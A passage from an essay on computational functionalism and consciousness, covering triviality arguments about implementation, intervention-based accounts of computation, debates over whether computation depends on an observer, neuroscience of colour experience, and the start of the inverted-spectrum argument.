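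The gate is a better example than the wall because both readings are simple and fit everything the gate would ever do. But it supports a weaker conclusion. Putnam's argument, if sound, would mean that every object performs every computation, whereas the gate shows only that a good mapping may not be the only one. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex.

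### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks the mistake is about what a program is. The rule "A leads to B" means that whenever the machine is in A, however it got there, it will go into B. This requires more than B having come after A on some occasion. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "2.1 or 4.0 volts" is not a natural physical state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

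The wire fails this test. It went from 2.1 to 3.4 volts once, but it might have gone to 1.7 volts if somebody had switched on a kettle nearby, and f does not pair 1.7 volts with anything. A program also has rules that a particular run never uses. The game has a rule for what happens when health reaches zero, even if this player survives. Putnam's recipe copies only the trace of a program, the states it passes through on one run. Campero and colleagues likewise argue that a device that once went through states we can label "3 × 3 = 9" does not multiply unless it would also have given the right answer for other numbers.

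Chalmers then found a way for a rock to pass the test. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays as it is set (such as a scratch on the surface). We can write the rock's state as a pair of numbers, with the clock's state first and the dial's second. With the dial at 1, the rock would go through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, and we pair these with the program's states in order, as Putnam did. If the program has a state that this run never reaches, we pair it with [1,2], and pair [2,2], [3,2] and the rest with the states that follow it. We repeat this with new dial settings until every program state is paired. Every rule now holds, including the rules for states that never occur, because the rock would go through the second series if the dial were at 2.

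Chalmers concluded from this that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so each starting state leads to one fixed sequence, which eventually repeats. A videotape of a person's life also goes through a fixed series of states, but the person would have acted differently in different circumstances. When a machine has inputs, its next state can depend on what it receives. Suppose the switching machine switches when it receives a 1 and stays in the same state when it receives a 0. The wire would implement this machine only if its voltage responded differently to the two inputs, and a stray voltage doesn't.

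Even this leaves a loophole for systems that keep a record of their inputs. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another first works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the first machine, each history of inputs puts it in a different state, so we can pair its states with those of the prime-tester and satisfy every rule. Chalmers found this result counterintuitive but accepted it for finite-state automata.

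Chalmers's solution was to describe minds with automata whose states have parts. Each state is a list [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. Each item in the list has its own rule for changing and must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The simple machine with its record of inputs has no separate regions that affect one another as the steps of a prime test do. He concluded that very few physical systems would have the structure a complex automaton of this kind requires.

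Shagrir thinks a problem remains, because one system could implement several automata at once. If each automaton were enough for a different mind, a single brain would have more than one mind. This is the ambiguity of the AND/OR gate on a larger scale, and asking what the system would have done does not remove it.

The requirement about what would have happened also makes it harder to understand how a computation could be an experience. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined blocking a connection in a part of the system that was idle at the time. The system would then respond wrongly to some input that it never in fact receives, so strictly speaking it would no longer implement the same program. Yet everything that actually happens in it would be the same, and it is hard to believe that its experience would change. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop raised a related objection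 to Chalmers. Bishop argued, without defending Putnam's theorem, that any open system still reproduces the trace of a program's run over a finite time. If the trace is enough for experience, then rocks, clouds and rivers have experiences.

Chalmers can reply that the trace isn't enough, but Maudlin's case makes that reply harder to defend. The case is less of a problem for an identity theorist. If the experience of red is a certain pattern of firing, it occurs whenever that firing does, even if a connection elsewhere is blocked.

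### Mechanisms

*Computational implementation* (Ritchie and Piccinini, 2018) starts from the common-sense view that digital computers compute, and perhaps minds do, but rocks don't. On the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* examines the account's main ingredients: rules, medium-independence and teleological functions. A rule is medium-independent if it could apply equally well to voltages, gears or water in pipes. A part's teleological function is what the part is for, as a heart is for pumping blood.

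This excludes the wire, since its stray voltage has no function and no part of the wire responds in the same way to 2.1 and 4.0 volts. It includes a memory chip. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) distinguishes two easily confused facts about a chip's digits. An engineer's choice to call the charged state "1" or "0" is arbitrary. But the chip's circuitry groups many slightly different charges together by responding to them in the same way, and this grouping does not depend on the engineer.

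A physicalist about consciousness may not want to appeal to functions. If what a part is for depends on its evolutionary history, then whether a brain computes depends partly on its owner's ancestors, and so do the owner's experiences if they are computational. Lewis's theory of the madman's pain had much the same problem. The observation about grouping is more useful here, and it does not need the appeal to functions.

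### Changing the state and watching the result

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns the demand for real causal structure into a test. Its example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two shapes and then two faces, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs are identical or if both pairs are different.

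A small program can solve it. Variable B1 is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't. B2 does the same for the faces. The answer, C, is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal and 0 if they aren't. If both pairs match, B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we then force B2 to be 0 while the faces still match, B1 and B2 are no longer equal, so C becomes 0.

A brain implements this program, on Geiger and colleagues' account, only if some feature of its activity corresponds to B2 in the same way. If a scientist forced that feature into the condition that corresponds to 0, the person would have to give the wrong answer, and all the other possible changes would have to have the right results too. The formal condition is

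τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the physical system, H is the program, i is a change we make to the physical system, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the program, and τ translates physical states into program states. If we change the physical system, let it run and translate the outcome, we must get the same result as if we make the corresponding change to the program and run it.

The mapping for the wire makes predictions we can test. It pairs 3.4 volts with B, and B leads to A. So if we force the wire to 3.4 volts at noon, a second later it should be at 2.1 or 4.0 volts, the voltages paired with A. If we force it to 4.0 volts, it should drop to 3.4. We have no reason to expect a stray voltage to do either.

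Researchers can run such tests on artificial neural networks because they can set any part of a network to any value. In 2024 Geiger and other colleagues examined a network that had learned to solve the matching puzzle. No group of its units corresponded to B1 or B2, but they found the program's structure when they described the network's activity with new variables, each a weighted mixture of the activities of individual units.

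This shows that a useful mapping can be fairly indirect, and raises the question of how indirect it may be. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on this, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it, provided the network is large enough and meets a few other conditions. That is close to what Putnam said about systems with the right inputs and outputs, except that these mappings also pass the test of intervention. They are extremely complicated, and Sutter and colleagues found them strikingly hard to learn in practice.

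Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but argue that not all of them explain what it does. A good explanation should predict new behaviour. If a child really uses the program with B1 and B2, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces, but a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect that.

This is a sensible policy for scientists, but it isn't enough for functionalists about consciousness. Geiger and colleagues say that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the aims of the people who want it. But whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on those aims, so a functionalist needs a limit on mappings that comes from the system itself.

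### Lerchner's argument

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in March 2026 that no such limit exists. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, presents this as a refutation of computational functionalism that does not require a theory of consciousness, only a correct account of computation. The argument has six steps:

1. A physical system implements a computation only under a mapping f from its physical states to abstract ones.
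2. Physics can provide stable states, as when a transistor settles at five volts. Lerchner calls this discretization. It can't provide alphabetization, which means assigning those states to a finite set of symbols and counting many slightly different voltages as the same symbol.
3. Only a mapmaker can alphabetize. A mapmaker is an active agent that already has experiences. It forms the concept "red" by extracting what its experiences of red have in common, and then assigns some physical token to the concept.
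4. Computation therefore depends on consciousness. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness, but the true order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation.
5. Manipulating symbols can simulate a process but can't instantiate it, because instantiating a process means reproducing the physical dynamics that make it up. A graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis produces no glucose.
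6. So no system becomes conscious just by running a program, however complex the program is.

Lerchner supports the second step with a case he calls the melody paradox. A device goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. Under one key for interpreting the voltages, the sequence is a tune. Under others, it is the same tune backwards or a stream of stock prices. The voltages give no reason to prefer any of these readings over the others.

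Lerchner thinks that experience is wholly physical, and that an artificial system could have it if it had the right physical constitution. An identity theorist who thinks the experience of red is a certain kind of electrical and chemical activity could accept the conclusion of his argument.

The third step is the weakest. A voltage can't be described as a symbol unless somebody describes it, but the same is true of describing a mountain as a mountain, and it doesn't follow that mountains depend on us. One of Lerchner's own examples also counts against him. He says that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts in a computer is physically real but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as identical. But if both voltages are on the same side of the next transistor's threshold, that transistor will respond to them in the same way, and would still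 do so if everybody forgot what the computer was for.

### What depends on the observer

Ma and Kanai developed this kind of answer in June 2026. They agree with Searle and Lerchner that labels such as "1", "red" or "stock price" depend on an observer, and that consciousness can't depend on labels. They propose two conditions that any computational property must meet to be relevant to consciousness.

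To count as the state of a computation, a physical property must meet two conditions. First, it must stay the same when we rename the system's variables. For example, swapping the x and y axes of a graph changes a triangle's coordinates but not its angles. Second, the property must belong to an organised set of parts that constrain one another, and must show up in how the system responds to interventions.

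A strip made of two metals, which bends when it gets warm, meets the renaming condition but has only one relevant variable, so there is nothing to organise. A lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for each input, can match a system's behaviour without having its interacting parts. A recording can match everything the system did on one occasion, but if someone alters a state halfway through, the later states do not change as the original system's would have. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network whose activity settles into one of several stored patterns, meets both conditions. It returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance, while a larger one sends it into a different pattern. Ma and Kanai regard the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so they do not suggest that such a network is conscious.

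They reply to Lerchner by sorting the choices that people make when they describe a computation into three "tiers":

- **Labels.** Someone calls a voltage "1", or calls a series of voltages a tune.
- **Boundaries and variables.** Someone decides which neurons belong to the system, whether to measure their firing rates or their membrane potentials, and which interventions to consider.
- **Grain.** Someone decides how finely to divide the system's states.

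The melody paradox concerns labels, which are arbitrary. Interpreting a device's states as a tune or as a list of stock prices leads to exactly the same predictions about what the device will do if someone interferes with it, so neither label can be wrong. Scientists can, however, choose the wrong boundaries and variables, because their choice leads to predictions about how the system will respond to interventions, and those predictions may fail. Ma and Kanai hold that once scientists have settled the boundaries and variables, the system's own dynamics determine the grain. One proposed measure, effective information, favours the grain at which setting the system's present state tells us most about its next state.

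Lerchner anticipated part of this. He holds that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "readout" has already alphabetized it. Ma and Kanai answer that finding out what happens when someone changes a state is different from naming it. They seem to be right. Giving 2.1 and 4.0 volts on the wire the same letter is harmless, but the claim that they form a single state of a switching machine is false, and an experiment could show this.

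They admit that they have no principle by which the system itself determines its boundaries and variables. Different measures can also rank different grains highest in the same brain, and which measure matters depends on what consciousness is. This is a serious gap in our knowledge, but it does not make consciousness depend on an observer, just as chemists' past disagreements about how to classify the elements did not make the elements depend on chemists.

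### Defining a state by its future

A companion paper gives a mathematical way to pick out states without labels. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define a state by what the system would do next under every possible series of inputs. Let b_x(w) be the output of a system that starts in state x and receives the series of inputs w. Then x and y are the same functional state if

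b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

In Block's Coke machine, S1 and S2 are different states because a nickel produces a Coke in S2 and nothing in S1. Suppose the machine also contains a lamp that never affects what it delivers. Then "S1 with the lamp on" and "S1 with the lamp off" are the same functional state. Once we have fixed what counts as an input and an output, the machine's behaviour determines how many functional states it has, regardless of what anyone calls them or whether anyone is looking.

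On its own, this definition leads back to behaviourism. The prime-tester that always prints 0 would have only one functional state, since nothing that happens inside it affects its output. A lookup table with the right answers for every series of inputs would have the same functional states as a brain. Kanai and Ma used the definition in earlier work but now regard it as incomplete for this reason. Their revised definition also counts changes to the system's internal parts as inputs, and measurements of those parts as outputs. The prime-tester then has many states again, because interfering with its calculation would change later steps.

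They also distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it. A system implements a program if its states follow the program under some code for all the relevant inputs, even if it takes a clever observer to find that code. It intrinsically realizes the program only if each group of physical states that the code treats as one also makes a real difference to how the system behaves and responds to interference. This condition is meant to be the limit on mappings that comes from the system itself.

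Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, then anything that realizes the same organisation is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. Lerchner's comparison with photosynthesis doesn't refute this. A simulated leaf makes no glucose because glucose is a particular chemical, but the two sides disagree about whether experience is like glucose in this respect. The fifth step of Lerchner's argument therefore assumes what he needs to prove.

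### Whether the state means anything to the system

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner and answer Kanai. They grant that a physical system's causal organisation does not depend on an observer, but they deny that this rescues computational functionalism, for two reasons.

Bishop and Nasuto argue that "the right organisation" is still an abstraction. Because many physically different systems could have it, they say, it is a type and not a particular thing, and a mapmaker has to decide which systems belong to the type. But the same argument applies to their own view that consciousness depends on metabolism, by which a living thing continually produces and maintains its own parts. Bacteria and whales both do this, so having a metabolism is also a type, and a mapmaker would have to decide which systems belong to it.

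Their other, more substantial reason is that finding a computation in the physical workings of a brain or a chip does not give its states any significance for the system itself. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal will die if it doesn't eat. A number stored in a computer may have all the right causes and effects, but nothing is at stake for the computer. Bishop and Nasuto cite a mobile robot that was controlled by a culture of living rat neurons and showed no sign of agency or understanding. They take this to show that neurons lose their significance outside a living body. But the culture also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have expected the same result.

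A state can, in a modest sense, mean something because of what it does. Geiger and colleagues give three requirements for a state to represent something. It must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The physical counterpart of B2 meets all three. It varies with whether the faces match, the answer depends on it, and if someone forces it to 0 while both faces are smiling, the system gives the wrong answer. No observer has to assign this meaning to it, although Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings.

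Bishop and Nasuto would say that this is still not meaning for the system. A functionalist can answer that "mattering" also consists of causes and effects, such as an animal's tendency to look for food and give up other things to get it. Neither side has an argument here that the other should accept. The disagreement closely resembles the one about whether an account of pain's role leaves out the feeling.

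Lewis's version of the view depends less on these replies than computational functionalism does. His small theory of seeing red mentions tomatoes, blood, grass and the spoken word "red", and it requires certain states to cause others. Relabelling a rock's states can't make it see red, because tomatoes don't cause those states and the states don't lead to speech. Lewis did not claim that the roles are computational. Functionalists who make that claim need something like Ma and Kanai's conditions, which give them a good answer to the objection that a brain computes only because an observer interprets it that way.

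Ma and Kanai's account of computation does not explain experience, and they explicitly set aside both the explanatory gap and the hard problem. They assume only that computational structure is a candidate for what matters to consciousness, and leave open which structures would matter and whether digital computers could have them. Someone could accept every fact about which computations a brain carries out, agree that these facts do not depend on an observer, and still ask why carrying out the computations feels like anything.

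## Which neural patterns the word "red" could name

If "the experience of red" names a brain state, the brain must contain a state that fits the name. For Lewis, this is whatever state links things such as ripe tomatoes to the belief that something red is there. Neuroscientists have found a lot of brain activity that fits part of this description, but they have had more trouble showing which activity the experience depends on, and they disagree about what makes any of it conscious.

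### From the eye to the cortex

Colour vision starts with three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells that people use in daylight. L-cones respond best to long wavelengths, M-cones to medium ones and S-cones to short ones. A cone's response depends on the brightness of the light as well as its wavelength, so one cone can't distinguish a dim light that suits it from a bright light that doesn't. Information about wavelength comes only from comparing different types of cone, and much of it is lost even then. For example, the red and green lights of a computer screen can together affect the cones just as a pure yellow light would, and people see yellow in both cases. So even at this first stage, the cones' activity tracks the balance between the three types, and many different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same balance.

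Cells in the retina make the first comparisons between cone responses and send the results towards the cortex in two channels. One carries roughly L − M, the difference between the L-cone and M-cone responses, and the other roughly S − (L + M). *Tuning of cortical color mechanisms revealed using steady-state visually evoked potentials* (Rozman, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as running from teal to red and the second from violet to lime, though researchers loosely call them "red-green" and "blue-yellow". Activating one channel alone does not produce a pure hue, such as a red with no trace of yellow or blue (Goddard and Mullen, *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*). A strong L − M signal helps to cause the experience of red, but it is a poor candidate for the experience itself, because the two channels don't divide up colours as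 people do.

The cortex recodes these signals. Rozman and colleagues showed people a checkerboard whose odd and even squares flickered at two different rates, and recorded electrical activity at the scalp. When the same neurons process both sets of squares, the recording contains an extra rhythm at the sum of the two rates. This rhythm weakened as the two sets differed more in hue. It weakened in much the same way for in-between hues as for the hues that define the two channels, so the cortex probably has mechanisms that respond best to the in-between hues.

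A tomato reflects different light at noon and at dusk, but it looks red at both times. In 1983 the neurobiologist Semir Zeki reported that some cells in V4, a colour-sensitive area of the monkey's visual cortex, responded to a patch when it looked a certain colour to a human observer, even after he changed the wavelengths coming from it. The colour-sensitive cells he studied in V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, responded to the wavelengths instead. The difference between the two areas is probably less sharp than that, but activity in later visual areas generally corresponds better to the colours of surfaces, which are what people usually report.

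### Decoding colours from brain scans

The standard way to look for colour in the human cortex is functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned five people while they looked at drifting rings in eight equally light colours, spaced evenly around a colour circle. The participants also watched a stream of letters in the centre and pressed a button whenever a black K immediately followed a white one, which kept their eyes and attention steady. A computer program learned the patterns for each colour from all but one of the scanning runs, then tried to identify the colours in the remaining run. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

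| Area | Average accuracy for one person | Accuracy with all five people's data combined | Do similar colours have similar patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 56% | 93% | No |
| V2 | 42% | 73% | No |
| V3 | 39% | 73% | No |
| V4 | 33% | 73% | Yes |
| VO1 | 27% | 48% | Yes |
| MT+ | 20% | 32% | No |

VO1 lies just in front of V4, and MT+ responds mainly to motion. Brouwer and Heeger calculated the combined figures by treating the five people's voxels as if they belonged to one large brain, so these figures do not show that a program can learn the colours from one person and recognise them in another. The pattern of more and less active voxels distinguished the colours, while the average activity of an area did not reliably do so.

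To compare the patterns, Brouwer and Heeger reduced each to the two numbers that captured most of the variation and plotted it as a point. In V4 the eight colours formed a rough circle in the same order as on the colour circle, and in VO1 they did too, with one exception. In V1 the points for each colour clustered more tightly, which is why the program did so well there, but neighbouring clusters often represented dissimilar colours.

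They also modelled each voxel's response to a hue h as

r(h) = w₁c₁(h) + w₂c₂(h) + … + w₆c₆(h).

Here c₁ to c₆ are six idealised channels, each responding most to one hue and less to neighbouring hues, and the weights w₁ to w₆ give each channel's contribution to the voxel. The model can identify a colour missing from its training data. In V1 its accuracy fell from 81% for familiar colours to 45% for new ones, whereas in V4 it reconstructed new colours almost as well as familiar ones.

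Unlike the arbitrary codes in Tomasik's program, the patterns in V4 preserve the resemblances between colours. That makes a V4 pattern a better candidate for the experience of red than a V1 pattern, even though a computer can identify colours more accurately from V1. Decoding accuracy measures how much researchers can learn from a scan, and the rest of the brain may not use the same information. Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, also decoded colour from regions they had selected for their response to shape.

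Functional MRI is too slow to show how a pattern develops in a fraction of a second. Goddard and Mullen used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, while eight people saw brief flashes of 14 hues at three levels of brightness. The responses first fell into broad clusters of similar hues, then differed more finely from hue to hue. A glimpse of red therefore produces a sequence of patterns, and anyone who identifies the experience with a pattern has to say whether it is an early one, a late one or the whole sequence.

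### Predicting a colour from other people's brains

In 2025 the Tübingen neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels tested whether a program could identify the colour one person was seeing after learning only from other people's brain responses to colour. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing*, describes the procedure. Fifteen adults first watched a black-and-white checkerboard move slowly across their field of view. This showed the researchers which voxels in each brain responded to which part of the scene, and a model used these responses to match up the brains. In other scans the participants saw expanding red, green or yellow rings at two levels of brightness. The program learned from some participants' responses to the colours and identified the colours another participant was seeing significantly more often than chance.

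In the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), Bartels stressed that the team had matched up the brains without using colours, to avoid biasing the results. The method works because responses to colour vary across the map of visual space in a similar way in different people. In some areas, for example, the voxels for the centre of gaze responded more strongly to yellow, and those for the edges responded more strongly to red or green. The program could therefore have identified a colour from which parts of the map responded most strongly, without finding a code for red that different brains share at every point in the visual field. A small red spot looks red wherever it is, so the large-scale pattern that red rings produce is probably not what "red" names.

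The experiment is evidence against the idea that each brain organises its responses to colour in its own haphazard way, though the stimuli included no blue. It does not show that red looks the same to different people. Bannert said "we are not solving the 'hard problem' of consciousness", and thought people's experiences could differ drastically even if their neural patterns were similar.

### Changing the activity and asking what people see

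In all these experiments the researchers changed the light, which changed both the brain activity and the experience. To show that the experience depends on the activity, they have to change the activity some other way. Retinal implants do this in people who lost their sight when their light-sensitive cells degenerated, by stimulating the surviving cells of the retina with electricity. *Color and cellular selectivity of retinal ganglion cell subtypes through frequency modulation* reports that five of seven implant users saw bluer spots when the researchers raised the frequency of the pulses. As the frequency rose from 6 to 120 pulses a second, one user's spots changed from mostly yellow and white to mostly blue. The users had been blind for decades, and the researchers used no light to produce the spots.

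Other researchers used tiny flashes of light to stimulate about 150 single cones in two people with working eyes, testing each cone at least 20 times. They told The Ophthalmologist that each cone tended to produce either white or a colour, not a random mixture of the two. So what someone sees depends on which cone responds as well as on the light.

Experiments on the cortex bypass the eye. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) studied a patient who had strips of electrodes on the underside of his brain for medical reasons. They found sites that responded more to coloured pictures than to black-and-white ones, and others that responded to faces. They then passed a weak current through these sites while he looked at ordinary objects. *How Can We Trick the Brain Into Seeing Rainbows and Faces?* (2019) describes how stimulating the colour site made him see a rainbow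 on a black box, a ball, a doctor's face and a sheet of paper with Japanese writing. The objects themselves looked the same as before. Stimulating the face site made him see faces on the box, the ball and the paper, but no rainbows.

Compared with decoding, this is much better evidence that activity in the region can produce an experience of colour. Schalk and colleagues warned against assuming that whatever scientists can decode from an area affects what people do. But they studied only one patient, who saw a rainbow rather than a patch of red. The current presumably excited neurons with many colour preferences at once, and it may also have affected other areas connected to the site.

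*Color Perception Matches Selectivity in Human Early Visual Cortex* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2019) came closer to linking a particular colour to particular neurons. It found that a small region's colour preference, measured from its electrical response to things the person saw, matched the colour the person reported when the region was stimulated with a current. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* notes that stronger currents can also make a coloured spot look yellowish or white. A likely explanation is that the current spreads to neighbouring neurons that prefer other colours. If so, the stronger current changes the colour by changing the pattern of neural activity, as the physicalist would predict.

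Stimulating a visual area does not always produce the experience associated with it. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, people almost always noticed stimulation of V1, V2 and V3 but rarely noticed it in later areas. When they did see something, it was a simple shape or colour, and nobody saw a face even when the current went to the face area. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes similar disagreements between earlier studies. Artificial currents don't resemble the brain's normal activity very closely, so failing to produce an experience by stimulating an area is weak evidence that the area has nothing to do with that experience.

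### Losing colour after brain damage

Damage to the underside of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, can take away colour vision while the eyes still work normally, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia. Patients say everything looks grey, although they often see brightness normally, as *Assessing higher-order visual functions* explains. If the damage is on only one side, the patient may lose colour in half of the visual field and not notice. A doctor can demonstrate the loss by moving a coloured object slowly across the midline, because its colour stands out when it enters the normal half.

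This is evidence that the region is necessary for normal colour experience, in addition to the evidence from stimulation that activity there can produce it. *Behavioral deficits and cortical damage loci in cerebral achromatopsia* collected 92 published cases and found that nearly all the patients had trouble telling colours apart, but some much more than others. The damage also varies a great deal, since strokes and injuries do not follow the boundaries of brain areas. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* reports that in one series of 83 patients with damaged colour vision, 88% also had gaps in their visual field and 72% could not recognise familiar faces. Still, *The anatomy of cerebral achromatopsia* reports that the damage tends to overlap in a restricted region close to where researchers place human V4.

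The damaged region might contain the patterns that "red" names, or it might only pass on signals that other areas need, as a cable does for a loudspeaker. So the effects of the damage don't show that the experience of red happens there. Together, the three kinds of evidence are good evidence that V4 and its neighbours contribute something to the experience of colour that V1 alone can't. They don't show that a pattern in V4 would be an experience of red without the rest of the brain.

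### Colour signals without awareness

The brain can also process colours that the person does not see. If red and green lights alternate fast enough, people see a steady yellow. In 1997 Moshe Gur and Max Snodderly recorded from colour-sensitive cells in V1 of monkeys and found that many still followed the alternation at rates too fast for humans to see it. If human cells do the same, a person's V1 can contain separate signals for red and green while the person sees neither.

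Unseen colours can also affect behaviour. In 2004 Bruno Breitmeyer, Tony Ro and Neel Singhal briefly showed people a coloured disc and then a ring that hid it. The disc's colour still affected how quickly people identified the ring's colour. This effect seemed to depend on the wavelengths of the disc's light, not on the colour people would have seen. Similarly, a patient known as SB, who has colour blindness caused by brain damage (cerebral achromatopsia), can tell some very saturated colours apart, probably without consciously experiencing the difference.

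So a pattern can carry the information "red" without being an experience of red. This is a serious problem for an identity theorist who identifies the experience with a pattern in V1. Lewis can deal with it more easily, because the flickering signals in V1 do not lead people to believe or say that something red is there, so they do not fill the role.

These experiments can't exclude the possibility that people had fleeting experiences of colour that they couldn't report or remember, because researchers rely on reports to find out what people experience. But if an unreported signal in V1 might be an experience, so might a signal in the retina, and hardly anybody thinks that.

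### One word for many patterns

Even if scientists agreed on the right area, "the experience of red" would not name exactly the same activity in everyone. Ribeiro, York and colleagues (2023) argue in *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* that the maps of visual space in V2 and V3 vary enough between people to challenge the standard account of their organisation. Bannert and Bartels had to match up their participants' brains before they could compare them. No neuron in one person's brain corresponds to a particular neuron in another's, so a pattern that two people share can't be a list of which neurons are firing.

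The pattern may also change over time within one brain. In 2021 Tyler Marks and Michael Goard recorded from the same neurons in the visual cortex of mice over several weeks. Responses to simple stripes stayed fairly stable, but those to natural films gradually changed. Nobody knows whether people's responses to red drift in this way. If they do, and red still looks the same, then the experience can't depend on exactly which neurons take part.

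An identity theorist can reply that the experience of red is a more general kind of state, such as having a pattern in V4 that lies between the patterns for orange and purple. The neurons could then differ as long as the arrangement of patterns stayed the same. This reply also brings the identity theory closer to functionalism, because it identifies the state partly by its relations to other states.

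The word "red" also covers many shades. Before the main experiment, Goddard and Mullen had participants sort every stimulus into one of six categories, including "red/pink" and "orange". Not everyone drew the boundaries in the same places, so the researchers defined the categories separately for each person. The boundaries in the cortex may also depend on what someone is doing. Goddard and Mullen describe a study in which Brouwer and Heeger found that responses in V4 and VO1 clustered by colour category, especially while people were categorising colours.

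"The experience of red" is therefore best understood as a name for a range of patterns that has no sharp boundary. Some reddish oranges will produce patterns that are not clearly inside or outside the range. This need not trouble a physicalist, because English speakers also hesitate over whether to call such colours red, and Lewis allowed a name to apply to whatever fits well enough. Finding a sharp boundary in the brain would be more suspicious, because people's use of the word has none.

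### What makes a pattern conscious

Theories of consciousness disagree about what would make some colour patterns conscious and others not. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which develops Baars's idea of a shared blackboard, a pattern becomes conscious when a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, makes it available across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and its supporters think the relevant network lies mostly at the back of the brain. Which theory is right affects what "the experience of red" names. If workspace theory is right, a pattern in V4 would be at most part of the experience, since the rest of the brain must have access to it. If integrated information theory is right, the experience could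 be complete without the prefrontal cortex.

The Cogitate consortium tested the two theories directly. Supporters of each theory and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues report results from 256 people, of whom 120 had functional MRI, 102 had magnetoencephalography and 34 had electrodes inside their skulls. The participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few particular targets. The test did not cover colour, but the theories are supposed to apply to every kind of visual experience.

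The researchers first asked where the brain holds information about what a person is seeing. Using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, a program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy. Using signals from the prefrontal cortex, its accuracy was about 70%. Both results were better than the 50% expected from guessing, which was consistent with both theories. The program could also tell which way a face was pointing from the signals at the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal ones. People see which way a face is pointing, so workspace theorists have to explain why the prefrontal cortex contained so little sign of it.

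The second test was about how the brain maintains an experience over time. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted one burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both bursts, although the same analysis found that pattern at 10 electrodes in other areas. Integrated information theory did better on this test, but its prediction did not hold for every feature of the picture. Information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the brain after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer.

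The third test was for synchronised activity between brain areas. According to integrated information theory, fast rhythms like those Crick and Koch had once proposed as the basis of consciousness must stay synchronised across the back of the brain throughout an experience. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchronisation. Using their main measure, they also found no sign of the link that workspace theory predicted between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects, but using a second measure they did find one, at about the time the theory predicted.

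Both theories therefore failed on points that their own supporters had agreed were important. As *Beyond Cortical Signatures* recounts, the consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. They can do so because the experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the mathematical or computational idea behind it, so either side could keep its central idea and propose a different location. Participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment could not compare a conscious pattern with a similar unconscious one. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next planned test, which will compare the theories in mice and non-human primates.

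## Whether colours could be swapped while every role stayed the same

Bannert thought that red could look drastically different to people whose neural patterns are similar. In 1689, John Locke described an extreme case in which, because of some difference in two men's eyes, a violet produces in one man's mind the idea a marigold produces in the other's, and vice versa. Both men would still call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

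Modern versions usually exchange red and green. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, the two people go by the names Invert and Nonvert. They agree about which things are red and which are green, and they sort any pile of coloured cards in the same way, but a tomato looks to Invert the way grass looks to Nonvert. In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor turned the case into an argument against functionalism, which runs roughly as follows:

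1. It is possible for Invert and Nonvert to have the same functional organisation and yet for the same tomato to look different to them.
2. How a tomato looks to somebody is part of that person's mental state.
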